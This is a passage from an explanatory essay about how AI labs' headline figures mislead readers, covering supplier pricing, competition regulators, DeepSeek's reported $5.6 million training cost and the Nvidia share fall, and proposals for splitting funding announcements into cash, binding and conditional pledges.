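Suppliers may raise their prices when they know a customer is rich. Suppose a cloud company can provide a data centre for $9 billion a year, and a lab would pay up to $15 billion rather than wait. If the cloud company thinks the lab can afford only $11 billion, it will ask for that. If the lab then announces a huge funding round, the company may ask for $15 billion instead. Competition between cloud companies limits this, and there is no public case of a supplier raising its price because of a lab's announcement.

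Large totals also attract competition regulators. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a report on the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with OpenAI and Anthropic, noting that the labs had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. But the size of an investment rarely determines whether regulators can act. Britain's competition authority found in 2024 that it could not investigate Amazon's stake in Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's British sales were too small. In the US, investors who buy non-voting shares usually don't have to notify regulators in advance. A lab worried about regulators therefore gains more by changing the terms of a deal than by announcing a smaller number.

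Worries about spending are the strongest reason for labs to restrain the figures they announce, at least in 2026. Landymore reports that OpenAI's investors were worried about how quickly it used cash and frustrated by how little they could see of its finances. A lab that advertises enormous computing plans to suppliers must also explain them to its investors.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The most influential small number in AI came from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, gave the training cost of a model that rivalled the best American ones. DeepSeek had used 2,048 Nvidia chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, almost all of it for the main stage of training. It assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, so the cost was

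2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

The sum was the estimated cost of renting chips for one successful training run of about eight weeks. DeepSeek stated plainly that the sum excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also left out salaries and the price of buying chips. In January 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, roughly 90 times the published cost. DeepSeek has not confirmed this estimate.

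Markets reacted a month after the report came out. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons step by step, and its app soon topped Apple's download chart in the United States. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17% because investors feared that labs would need far fewer chips. The company lost about $590 billion in value, a one-day record for an American company. The $5.6 million figure had been public for weeks without causing alarm, so R1's quality and popularity must have contributed a great deal to the fall.

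Many readers compared the $5.6 million cost of one DeepSeek training run with American companies' total budgets. Stargate's $500 billion, announced the day after R1, is about 90,000 times as much, but it was a four-year plan for data centres that would train many models and serve customers. In an essay that month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a fairer comparison, of one training run with another. He wrote that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that DeepSeek's cost was roughly in line with the usual yearly fall in prices. Amodei was also defending his own company's spending and arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China.

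American politicians read the episode as a warning about China. President Trump called it "a wake-up call" for American industry, though he also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. Two days after the share price fell, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off AI trade and research cooperation with China. A strong Chinese model would have worried American politicians whatever it cost, so neither response shows that the cost figure alone changed policy.

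The figure was accurate for what it measured, but it supported two mistaken beliefs about the race: that American labs were wasting nearly all their money, and that anyone with a few million dollars could now compete at the frontier. The companies with the most at stake did not act as if they believed either. Two days after the crash, Meta stood by its plan to spend $60 billion to $65 billion that year, and it raised the forecast in the spring. By September, Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion, well above its value before the crash.

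DeepSeek published another small number in a September 2025 *Nature* article, which put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. This excludes the $5.6 million run on which R1 depended, and the other costs not counted in the $5.6 million, so it shouldn't be quoted as the cost of building R1.

### Splitting the total

The simplest remedy for inflated figures is to report the parts of a funding round separately. For OpenAI's autumn round in early November, a statement could have listed $11 billion received, up to $9 billion sought, and any binding pledges with their dates. OpenAI already reported its credit line separately in the spring and added that it "remains undrawn at close".

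| Line in the announcement | Who would find it most useful | Who would bear the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash received, with the date | Suppliers and job candidates | A lab that has collected little so far |
| Unconditional pledges, with payment dates | Lenders | Investors who would rather keep their payment plans private |
| Conditional pledges, with the conditions | Lenders and existing shareholders | The lab, because rivals could try to obstruct the conditions |
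| Pledges already announced | Anyone adding up the year's rounds | The lab, because its new total shrinks |

A lab could easily prepare the statement, since its investment contracts contain all this information, but it would have to give up leading with the larger number. Suppose two labs each have $60 billion in cash and binding pledges and another $40 billion in conditional ones. If one announces $100 billion and the other leads with $60 billion, a hurried reader will think the second lab has 40% less money, so neither wants to go first. An investor in both labs, as Amazon is in OpenAI and Anthropic, could ask them to use the same format, but it might then have to reveal more about its own terms.

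The SEC could require the split by adding a line for cash to Form D. Every start-up that files the form would have a little more work, and the SEC would also have to cover companies that use other exemptions. A rule that covered only some labs could make matters worse, because rivals might start to believe the exaggerations that remained, as in the earlier signalling example.

Disclosure rules would do little about leaked targets. Companies generally have no duty to correct rumours they did not start, and a lab raising money has good reason not to name a sum it might miss. Editors could handle these cases by writing "reportedly seeks" until the money arrives.

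For training costs, a lab could publish the cost of the final run alongside its total spending on research computing, which would have prevented most of the confusion over DeepSeek. But the total would also reveal roughly how many chips the lab has, which a Chinese lab subject to American export controls may be especially reluctant to disclose. It would also show any lab's rivals how much computing power the lab devotes to research.

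Data companies could act without waiting for labs or regulators. CB Insights, for instance, could apply its rule on instalments to the largest deals as well. Its staff would have to track payments for years, and subscribers would probably pay for this work. If a company and its investors kept the payment dates private, the staff would still have to guess.
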